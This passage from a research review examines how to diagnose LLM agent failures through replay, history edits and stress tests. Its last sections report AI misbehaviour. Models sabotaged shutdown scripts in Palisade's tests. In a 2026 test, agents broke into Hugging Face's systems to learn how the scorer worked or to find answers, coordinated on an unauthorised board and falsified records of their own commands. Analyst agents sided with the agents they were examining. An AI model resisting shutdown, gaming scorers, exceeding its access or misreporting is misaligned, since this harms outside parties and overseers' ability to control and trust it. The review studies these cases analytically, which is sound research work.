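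They repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) this way, and most repairs changed only a small part of the step. On a programming benchmark, they tested the repairs by running the code. On the other three benchmarks (mathematics, web search and medical browsing), a model predicted the outcome. Those three account for 354 of the 555 repairs, so nearly two-thirds of the repairs are predicted successes.

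| Method | What changes | Number of tries | Protection against a misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis (ReplayRCA) | One action | 5 continuations | Original action repeated 5 times at the same step |
| Shah (Causal Agent Replay) | The agent chooses a step again, or the user changes it | Many continuations | Confidence intervals, and a rule for choosing among steps |
| Ma and colleagues (DoVer) | A plan or instruction | 3 runs | Check that the agents carried out the edit |
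| *REFLECT* | A repair message added to the conversation | Not comparable | Placebo and wrong-step patches |
| Bonagiri and colleagues (CausalFlow) | One step | 3 corrections, of which one must work | Preference for the smallest edit |

### Changing only the history

People often explain an agent's failure by pointing to something it read or wrote earlier, saying that it was misled by its own mistake or that the conversation had become too long. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label based on the finished transcript can't establish such claims. Establishing them requires restoring the run to an intermediate point, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting the same agent continue.

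They describe four kinds of change. Suppose the refund agent wrote early in a long conversation that refunds fall to half the purchase price after fourteen days, and later paid a $40 refund.

- **Healed history.** The experimenter corrects the statement in the record. If the agent now pays $80, the wrong statement mattered.
- **Provenance swap.** The words stay the same but come from someone else, such as the customer. This tests whether the agent trusts a statement more because it made it.
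- **Placebo history.** Harmless text of the same length replaces the earlier conversation. If the agent still pays $40, the content of that conversation was probably not to blame.
- **Counterfactual injection.** The experimenter inserts the wrong statement into a run that did not contain it, to see whether the agent begins to pay $40.

Each result would call for a different fix. If the error's content causes the failure, the shop can correct the record. If the agent gives too much weight to its own statements, changing how the software labels their source may help. Neither fix would solve a problem caused by length alone.

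Researchers have tried versions of all four, for example by injecting errors into long tasks. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. This raised the rate at which the models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. The experiment used short math and logic problems and measured corrections, so it doesn't show how many failed longer tasks would succeed with the same change.

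Jiayuan Liu and colleagues studied models that played repeated games in which players can cooperate or betray each other. They replaced all but two rounds of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation. One model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The effect was smaller in weaker models. The history stayed about the same length, so length can't explain the change.

Once the agent has acted on the world, editing its history can leave the history out of step with the world. If the agent has already paid $40, deleting the payment from its history doesn't remove it from the database. The agent may then pay another $80, a mistake it would never have made in the original run. To measure the full effect of the wrong statement, the experimenter has to restart the run from before the payment, or change the history and the database together.

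Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept a method that infers causes from transcripts without replaying every case, provided that someone has checked it against a representative set of replayed cases and reported its accuracy and uncertainty. Such a method would be useful because replay takes a lot of computation. The ReplayRCA study, including pilots, needed more than 66,000 calls to language models, most of them for steps in the continuations.

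### When the restored run differs from the original

Replay depends on the restored run being the same as the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in AgentCE-Bench, an environment whose tools can fail at random. They saved 24 intermediate states and verified that the restored copies were identical to the originals. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

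When one tool call in twenty failed on average, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states. When one in five failed, it differed in 20. The runs differed because the saved state did not record how far the original run had moved along its sequence of random numbers, which is determined by a starting number, the *seed*. After a restore, the program began the sequence again from the start, so different tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

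Two common checks would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same saved state matched in all 24 cases because they started at the same wrong place in the sequence. The final grade never differed either, because the script retried a failed tool until it worked. A language model might respond differently to a failed tool call, but the experiment did not measure that.

Despite an error of this kind, the difference between the correction and the control is still informative if both start from the same restored copy. But the comparison then describes a slightly different run from the one someone wanted to explain. ReplayRCA largely avoids this problem because every tool in OpsWorld gives the same result for the same state and request.

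Other details can go wrong without producing an error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, for example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring copies of the database files had no effect until they also cleared a version held in memory. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem in AppWorld, examining which reconstructed states of failed coding runs are good enough for later analysis. It does not treat matching observations as evidence that a repair will be useful.

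The language model's behavior is often harder to reproduce than its environment's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and in four comparisons none of the answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Users of hosted models usually can't reproduce a run exactly, so they must compare success rates over many continuations.

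### One failure, several repairs

If an experimenter restores the run faithfully, includes a placebo and finds a large effect, the result shows that the replacement action makes the agent succeed more often from that point, but not that the failure began with the original action.

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 may lead to success, as may making it issue the right amount at step 40, and causal repair credits either change. But skipping the policy better explains why the agent issued the wrong refund. Supplying the right amount compensates for the mistake without showing where it came from.

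A diagnosing model can repair a failure without seeing the evidence that the agent missed. In the hardest OpsWorld tasks, some information appears only in images, such as a photographed form. Two of the diagnosing models could read only text, yet they scored +42.4 and +39.4 on these tasks, within the range of the models that could see the images. In about half of these failures, the agent had never opened an image, and making it do so often repaired the failure.

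Some failures take more than one change to fix. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a *minimal repair* as a set of changes that restores success when no smaller part of the set would. In the earlier example, the refund agent reads the old policy and enters the wrong order number, so the minimal repair includes both corrections. If the agent instead read the old policy and skipped a final check that would have caught the error, correcting either step would be enough.

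| Change | Old policy and skipped check | Old policy and wrong order number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the policy only | Succeeds | Fails |
| Correct the other mistake only | Succeeds | Fails |
| Correct both | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Minimal repairs | Either correction alone | Both corrections together |

Replaying each run with one step changed at a time makes each mistake in the first run look fully responsible for the failure and both mistakes in the second look harmless.

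Shah's method includes a way to divide the blame, based on the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much each mistake adds to the probability of failure over every possible order of the mistakes. In the first run, the second mistake in any order completes the failure, so each mistake gets the credit in half of the orders. In the second run, the first mistake in any order is enough, so each again gets the credit in half. Both runs therefore assign 50% of the blame to the policy and 50% to the other mistake. The shares are fair, but the shop can't tell from them whether it has to fix one thing or two.

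Li and colleagues look for every minimal repair that changes one or two messages. They test single messages first and then pairs, using a map of which messages influence which others to skip pairs that could not jointly affect the result. In 90 simulated workflows, the method found every minimal repair with an average of 25 reruns, instead of the 56 needed to try everything. It also found them all in 24 arithmetic tasks carried out by four small language-model agents. Replaying one message at a time missed every repair that needed two changes, as did a language model that only read the log.

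These conditions were favourable because Li and colleagues had planted the faults and had the correct messages ready to put back. They also left out pairs of messages where one influences the other, which would exclude cases where an agent misreads a policy and then miscalculates from it. When they hid a tenth of the links in the map, the method found the complete set of minimal repairs in only 55% of cases.

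Boman cautions that an improvement after changing one stage of a model's pipeline does not prove that stage is the only root cause. For example, language models sometimes miscount the letters in a word, and people often blame the tokeniser because it gives the model fragments of words rather than letters. Suppose a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" but counts them correctly when the user spells the word out. This may suggest that the tokeniser had hidden the letters, but it does not prove that the tokeniser was the only root cause.

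The number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. If the tokens are "straw" and "berry", the count is 1 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a network could in principle learn how many r's each token contains and add them up. Boman's argument shows that splitting a word into tokens need not lose the information needed to count its letters. Spelling the word out may help because it makes the count easier to compute, and better training might help as much without any change to the tokeniser.

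### What a reliable repair is good for

Many people who investigate a failure mainly want it to stop. Canale and Soulis argue that operators care about whether a correction works, and that a study of why agents fail also needs attribution labels. *Repair or Resample?* likewise finds that a symptom can guide an effective repair without identifying a single root cause. A doctor can treat a fever before knowing which infection caused it, and the shop can refund the remaining $40 today before knowing what caused the failure.

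Trying to repair a failure can also expose unsuspected problems. After examining the inconclusive cases, Ma and colleagues gave the browsing agent a tool to jump to the bottom of a page and improved its handling of PDF files. Changing only the coordinator's instructions could then solve three cases that they had been unable to test.

A repair that works in one replay may not help the next customer. Telling the agent to pay $80 fixes this refund, but the right amount will differ for another purchase. Deleting the old policy could prevent the same mistake in many future runs, though the shop can confirm this only by testing it on new requests.

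## What does putting a model under stress add to a list of its errors?

A stress test changes the conditions before a run starts, whereas replay changes one step of a run that has already failed. The experimenter gradually raises one demand, such as the length of the conversation, holds everything else fixed, and records how often and in what way the agent fails at each level.

Suppose the shop notices that many of its wrong refunds come from long conversations. Length may not be the cause, because customers with complicated requests also talk for longer. The shop therefore takes 100 past requests and runs each one four times, after 0, 20, 40 and 80 turns of small talk.

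| Added turns (invented figures) | Relied on old policy | Wrong order number | All failures | Old policy's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 67% |
| 40 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| 80 | 8 | 24 | 32 | 25% |

The requests are the same in every row, so difficult requests can't explain the rise. The shop set the number of turns itself, which makes this an intervention in Woodward's sense. If repeated runs give similar numbers, the shop can conclude that long conversations cause wrong order numbers.

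A list of the 32 failures in the bottom row wouldn't support that conclusion, because it would contain both kinds of error but wouldn't show that only one depends on length. The last column also shows why rates are safer than shares. The old policy's share of failures falls from 80% to 25%, even though the agent relies on the old policy exactly as often as before.

### Making a task longer without making it harder

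Longer tasks usually require more planning and knowledge as well as more steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which only the number of steps grows. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

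Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ, and the longest task it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it completes about 693.

Real models did worse than this. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in the first experiment, was nearly perfect on the first step, yet its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got about 95.5% of steps right or fewer. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately by checking whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an early mistake didn't count against later turns. Accuracy on individual turns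 still fell as the task went on.

### Putting mistakes into the history

The decline has two obvious explanations. The model's input was getting longer, and it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run, both happen together.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a model's earlier errors from the effect of a longer history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format and chose what proportion of them were wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100, so the history always covered the same number of turns.

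When every earlier answer was correct, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower still when some of the earlier answers were wrong, and it fell further as the proportion of wrong answers rose. Length can't explain this second drop, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because models learn during training to continue a text in the way it has begun, though their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

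Length and errors in the history affect accuracy differently depending on model size. Very large models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still became less accurate when it contained errors. A curve of accuracy against length would have combined the two effects.

Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, did not show self-conditioning. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this could be because the training rewards success on the task over continuing the text, or because the history leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove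 the effect.

Showing a model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy. This fits self-conditioning, but a shorter history contains both fewer mistakes and less text, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in), and their accuracy collapsed sooner.

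Even in this simple task, the same number of steps could be split into many short turns or a few long ones, and the models reacted differently to the split. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, whereas Gemma 3 12B did worst with turns of medium length. A claim that a model fails on long tasks is therefore incomplete without an account of what made them long.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled it. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they come from reading transcripts without changing the agents' histories.

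### What the labels in HORIZON add

HORIZON, the benchmark in Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, combines a stress test with a failure taxonomy. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions don't make a task longer. The researchers started with tasks that agents could solve, involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, then made them longer by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one.

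Success fell in all four domains, typically with a sharp drop at some point. With the robot arms, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 96% of the time on the shortest tasks, then 26%, 11% and 4% as the tasks became longer. If each level had added one independent sub-task of the same difficulty, success at the second level would have been about 93%, so a constant error rate per sub-task doesn't explain the drop. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the longer tasks also had more sub-goals and required more coordination between them.

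A language-model judge sorted the failures into seven categories, and a run could belong to several. One category, "History Error Accumulation", is a small early mistake that stays in the agent's working state and distorts what it does later. For example, a database agent builds a table without excluding deleted records, then bases all its later results on that table. Here the connection is easy to check by correcting the table and recalculating the results.

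In another example with the same label, the connection is much less clear. An agent counts how often the word "error" occurs in log files, sees eight lines in its output where it expected seven, and prints the output to find out why. It then abruptly starts counting the files in an unrelated directory. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute this to a gradual drift away from the task, but the agent might have done the same thing without the discrepancy.

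The label therefore shows that a reader saw an early mistake and a later failure and connected them. Two experts who labelled 40 failed runs had a kappa of 0.61, and the judge's agreement with one expert reached 0.84, so the categories are reasonably usable. But HORIZON varied the length of the task, not the errors in the history, so it can't show that accumulated errors caused the failures. In the robot tasks, accumulated errors can't be the whole cause if they only matter when the agent sees them. The agent wrote its entire plan before the simulator carried out any of it, so it never saw an action fail, but its success rate still collapsed.

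Wang, Bai and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their chart of failure types combines all task lengths within each domain, so it can't show this shift. They would need to give the rate of each failure type at each length, as in the shop's table.

### When stress affects the grading

Longer runs are also harder for the judge to assess. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models assess each step of an agent's run. Their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of the runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues also found that the best of six leading models identified the first mistake less than a third of the time in TRAVERSE, a collection of 2,518 human-annotated trajectories. If the mix of labels changes with run length, the judge's errors may be part of the reason.

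The apparent effect of a graded stress can come mostly from the judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models report information less faithfully when it contradicts what they have learned. Nine models turned lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, while others had names or dates swapped, such as one that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 instead of 1620.

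On a five-point scale, false facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 according to the judge that the researchers trusted more, and by 0.177 according to a second judge, whose scores matched human ratings less well. Even the smaller effect may not be real. The better judge scored higher than human raters did, by 0.35 points on true facts and 0.16 on false ones, and the 0.19-point gap between those errors is about four times the effect. Both judges' faithfulness scores also fell as the number of facts in the input increased.

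### Agents that inherit their own work

Software tests avoid the problem of an unreliable judge, though they can have their own faults. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) used tests to study coding agents that fix several related bugs in a row. They assembled 100 chains from 304 real bugs in 54 Python projects, and 97 of the chains contain three bugs each.

In one condition, the agent started each bug with a repository containing human developers' correct fixes for the earlier bugs. In the other, the repository contained the agent's own earlier fixes. Across seven models and three ways of managing their context, the average success rate per bug was 58.9% with the developers' fixes and 36.5% with the agent's own.

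| Earlier fixes in the repository | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

The agent has no earlier fixes to inherit at the first bug, so the two conditions should give the same result, and they nearly do. The top row shows that later bugs aren't harder in themselves, so the decline in the bottom row must come from the repository the agent inherited. The experimenters changed the earlier work and kept the later bug the same, which provides the kind of evidence that HORIZON's label lacks.

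In a third condition, the agent inherited its earlier conversation as well as its code. The average success rate barely changed, at 36.9%, and GPT-5.5 gained almost five points. The harm came mainly from the code rather than from reading a record of past mistakes. Jin and colleagues ran the models that can reason at medium reasoning effort, so the result fits the finding that reasoning models resist self-conditioning, although fixing software is very different from adding numbers.

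When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single file, the agent had changed too little there about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one project, the human fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed as a result. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that were not in any earlier report. In those cases, the agent may have done all that anyone could expect from the report.

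A later failure counts as a *chain error* if the agent fixes the same bug when it starts from the correct repository. Of 663 later failures, 318 (48%) were chain errors, but chance alone can produce many such cases. Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug 60% of the time whichever repository it starts from. When it fails with its own repository, it will still succeed about 60% of the time with the correct one, so about 60% of its failures will count as chain errors even though the inherited code made no difference. The fall in the success rate is better evidence that inherited code causes failures. Attributing an individual failure to the inherited code would require repeated attempts from both the agent's own repository and the correct one.

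### Systematic and random failures

A failure that recurs on every attempt and one that appears once in ten attempts call for different explanations. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the outputs scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the proportion of the total error, over a set of questions, that comes from variance:

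error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

Suppose three agents each handle the return of the $80 coffee grinder many times.

| Refunds paid | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $40 | $40 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| $40 half the time, $120 half the time | $80 | 0 | 1,600 | 1 |
| $40 half the time, $80 half the time | $60 | 400 | 400 | 0.5 |

The first agent's error is entirely systematic, and the second's is entirely random. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a corresponding formula based on probabilities. For programming tasks, they compare the tests that the code passes on each attempt.

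The researchers tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions that made the models reason for longer. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

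This comparison still isn't a stress test, because the models determined how long they reasoned. A model may reason for longer because its attempt has already become confused. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which is the opposite of what the correlation would suggest. Long reasoning is a sign of random error in these results, but they don't show that it causes such error. A larger budget may also help a model correct itself, and companies don't disclose exactly how the budgets work.

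In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on all questions. Their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note several limits to this conclusion. Bias is defined only where there is a known correct answer, and they did not study why incoherence increases. They believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, and worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model towards the wrong objective.

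The formula itself imposes another limit. The third agent in the table makes the same mistake every time it fails. If it pays $40 with probability q and $80 otherwise, its error is 1,600q and its squared bias is 1,600q², so its error-incoherence is

1 − q.

An agent that relies on the old policy in one run out of ten therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, even though all its failures have the same cause. The same formula applies to any single software test in the programming tasks, since the code either passes or fails. High incoherence shows that failures are intermittent, but it doesn't show that they differ from one another or lack a common cause. On a given test, incoherence also rises automatically as the model fails less often, which makes it harder to compare weak and strong models. This affects the comparison between long and short attempts less, because their accuracy was similar.

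### What is left to diagnose when failures are random

If the agent fails one run in ten on the same request with the same information, the best explanation for a particular failure may be that an unlucky random draw sent it down the wrong path. The shop can still ask why the agent fails 10% of the time rather than 1%.

To find out why some runs fail, the shop can compare successful and failed runs of the same request and look for where they diverge. Perhaps the agent words its search in two ways, one of which returns only the old policy. The shop can then hold the wording fixed and count how many runs fail. This would be an ordinary causal explanation, even though the wording varies by chance from run to run.

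Random failures also have a remedy that doesn't require a diagnosis. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts and found that the variance was inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. A shop could have its agent work out a refund three times before paying and accept the majority answer. If each attempt is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong at most 2.8% of the time, but an agent that always pays $40 will still pay $40.

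### Does stress reveal a limit or create one?

Some failures that appear only in long tasks could also have happened in short ones. An agent with a constant 1% chance of error per step completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, so a short test may easily miss the problem. It completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time, even though its error rate per step is the same, because it has more chances to fail.

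In self-conditioning, by contrast, the mistakes in the history make the next step less reliable. The coding agents in ChainSWE likewise failed on bugs that they could often fix in a correct repository. In both cases, the experimenters removed the suspected source of stress while keeping the agent at the same point in the task, and performance improved. If the error rate at that point had stayed the same, the stress would only have revealed an existing weakness.

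The distinction isn't absolute, because a network may have a tendency to repeat its own mistakes from the start, even if this has no effect until the first mistake. Behavioural experiments can establish when this tendency matters, but not how the network produces it. They may also create conditions that users rarely meet. Sinha and colleagues warn that their adding task leaves out many sources of error in real work, and that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for completing long tasks in practice.

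If long conversations fail more often only because they have more steps, each with the same chance of error, the shop needs an agent that is more accurate at every step. If the agent's earlier mistakes make its later steps less accurate, starting a fresh conversation with a corrected summary may be enough.

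## When a model misbehaves in a test, does naming the behaviour explain it?

Some failures look purposeful, as when a model disables a shutdown script, misreports what it did, or passes a test without doing the work. People call these self-preservation, deception and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). Each label names a motive, so applying it is a claim about what caused the behaviour.

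If a model acts for a certain purpose, it should act differently when the action no longer serves that purpose. Suppose a manager at the shop believes the agent refunded $40 instead of $80 to save the shop money. She can test this by planting an outdated policy that is more generous than the current one, such as one that adds $10 for postage. If the agent follows that policy too and pays $90, it was not trying to save money. In the original run, following the old policy and saving money led to the same payment, so she could not tell from the transcript which explanation was right.

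### Palisade's shutdown experiments

The best-studied case of this kind is shutdown resistance. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems, which they requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would run a shutdown script. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems.

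OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the script, sometimes even when it had been instructed in advance to comply if a shutdown message appeared. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted less often. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models Palisade tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

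The sabotage has at least two possible explanations. The model's goal might be to keep itself running, or it might only be to finish the maths problems, which a shutdown would prevent. Either goal would lead to sabotage in this set-up, so counting the sabotaged runs can't distinguish between them.

### Changing the instructions

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to separate the two motives. In their version of the environment, the model had to collect all the problems before submitting any answers. The shutdown warning arrived with the third problem, so a model that complied with the shutdown could not complete its task.

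They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, which do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions also say that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and explain how to comply | 100% |
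| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the first row, 93% of runs were non-compliant, but not all of these were sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script. Palisade would not have counted a run as non-compliant if the model looked around and then complied. The 16% in the second row also include some harmless exploration, but in some of those runs Gemini tried to rename the script or remove its permission to run.

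When Gemini disobeyed the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda inferred that the model could not tell which instruction took priority, so they rewrote the instructions to make this clear. They also told it to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes sent no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

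The last two rows are better tests of a survival motive. Such a motive should make a model resist more when it faces deletion, but Gemini complied every time. A survival motive would also give a model as much reason to resist a shutdown after the task as during it, whereas a motive to finish the task would give it no reason to resist afterwards. Gemini complied every time in that condition too, even without the clarified instructions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

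A perfect score doesn't prove that resistance never happens. If the true rate of resistance is r, the chance of seeing none in n runs is

(1 − r)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. The results are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each OpenAI model. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work in other environments, and it leaves room for a mild preference for survival. What the experiments count against is a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions.

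### Ambiguity or competing priorities?

Palisade had meanwhile clarified its own instructions. In the strongest version, allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. The ambiguity account therefore fits the results for o3 and o4-mini with Google DeepMind's wording, but it doesn't explain all the resistance by OpenAI's models with Palisade's wording.

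The two teams' different measures can't explain this, because Google DeepMind's was stricter and should have detected more resistance. Google DeepMind also found Palisade's wording less effective when it tried that wording in its own environment. One possible reason is that Palisade's instructions set a priority, while Google DeepMind's also explained how to comply.

A member of Palisade's team replied that the two groups largely agree. Palisade had never claimed that the models want to survive, and it also thinks the resistance comes substantially from something like a drive to complete the task. He did not think it mattered much whether some wording brings resistance to zero, because there are so many possible prompts that a determined researcher can find one to remove almost any behaviour. For the same reason, an example of bad behaviour means more if the researchers did not have to search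 hard for it, and he said Palisade had found this one on about its second attempt.

Others doubted that the instructions had been ambiguous. Gemini disobeyed in 16% of runs even when warned in advance that it must comply. One critic compared this to telling someone taking a maths quiz to let go of their pen if anybody tries to take it, which few people would understand as permission to hide the pen.

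A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested instead that models recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, a pattern AI safety researchers call *instrumental convergence*, but usually give more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, the new wording worked because it outweighed the argument for resisting shutdown, and there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

One of the investigators answered that explaining the results requires only a narrow form of this reasoning, in which the model resists shutdown because it would interrupt its current task. He saw no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter replied that the narrow form was already the worrying one, because a model that thinks harder will find that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

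The experiment can't settle this, because a sentence that gives shutdown precedence both removes ambiguity and adds emphasis. Researchers could instead pause the run at the shutdown message and ask a copy of the model what the user wants it to do. If the copy answers that the user wants it to shut down, but the original sabotages the script anyway, misunderstanding is not the cause.

### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

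In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must attack a practice target through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked, and less by stealing answers. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message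 board.

One reason is that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected data for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the data in the intended way. Many had tasks for which no intended way existed. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the targets. An agent in this position had little use for an answer key but could benefit from knowing how to fool the check.

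The belief was false. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had. An explanation of the attack therefore has to refer to what the agents believed, and the evidence for those beliefs is their written reasoning.

METR also had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag every motive they expressed.

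| Motive expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags barely separate the two main explanations, because at least 86 of the agents had both of the top two tags (97 + 89 − 100 = 86). METR's conclusion relies more on a second step, in which the model assigned each agent one primary motive. That motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

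METR is cautious about these numbers because it did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully. It also believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other runs for reasons other than copying a solution. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

The sample also includes agents that joined an attack already in progress, and these may have had different motives from the agents that started it. METR believes the search began after an agent noticed a dataset of another model's runs on a similar test. Such a dataset could contain both solutions and clues about scoring, so this origin fits either motive.

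Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, did most of the analysis. METR caught these analysts making errors and often siding with the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they were deliberately misleading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of the agents' own commands, although those METR found were small tests.

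OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. That fits either motive, since an agent could look for solutions or for information about the scorer in order to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the same actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The two descriptions are consistent if the agents were pursuing a passing score and had given up on doing the task as set.

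Unclear instructions explain less here than they might in the shutdown experiments. The agents were told to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope. METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. But the agents also received requests from one another and may have treated these as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. That training might explain the behaviour, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded it from the investigation.

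### What nobody could re-run

An internal OpenAI research model powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, and METR could not query it. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but not restart them under different conditions.

Three changes would have been especially informative:

- **Tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the final answer.** If they attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, most of them should lose interest.
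- **Replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones.** If impossibility was the cause, far fewer agents should look for ways to cheat.
- **Hide the other agents' messages.** If agents joined because others had asked them to or were already taking part, they should stay out.

Impossible tasks play an important role in METR's account, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one. But an impossible task was probably not enough on its own. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If tasks were distributed evenly, thousands of agents had impossible ones, yet only about 1,200 used the message board. The others may have given up, run out of time or never found the board.

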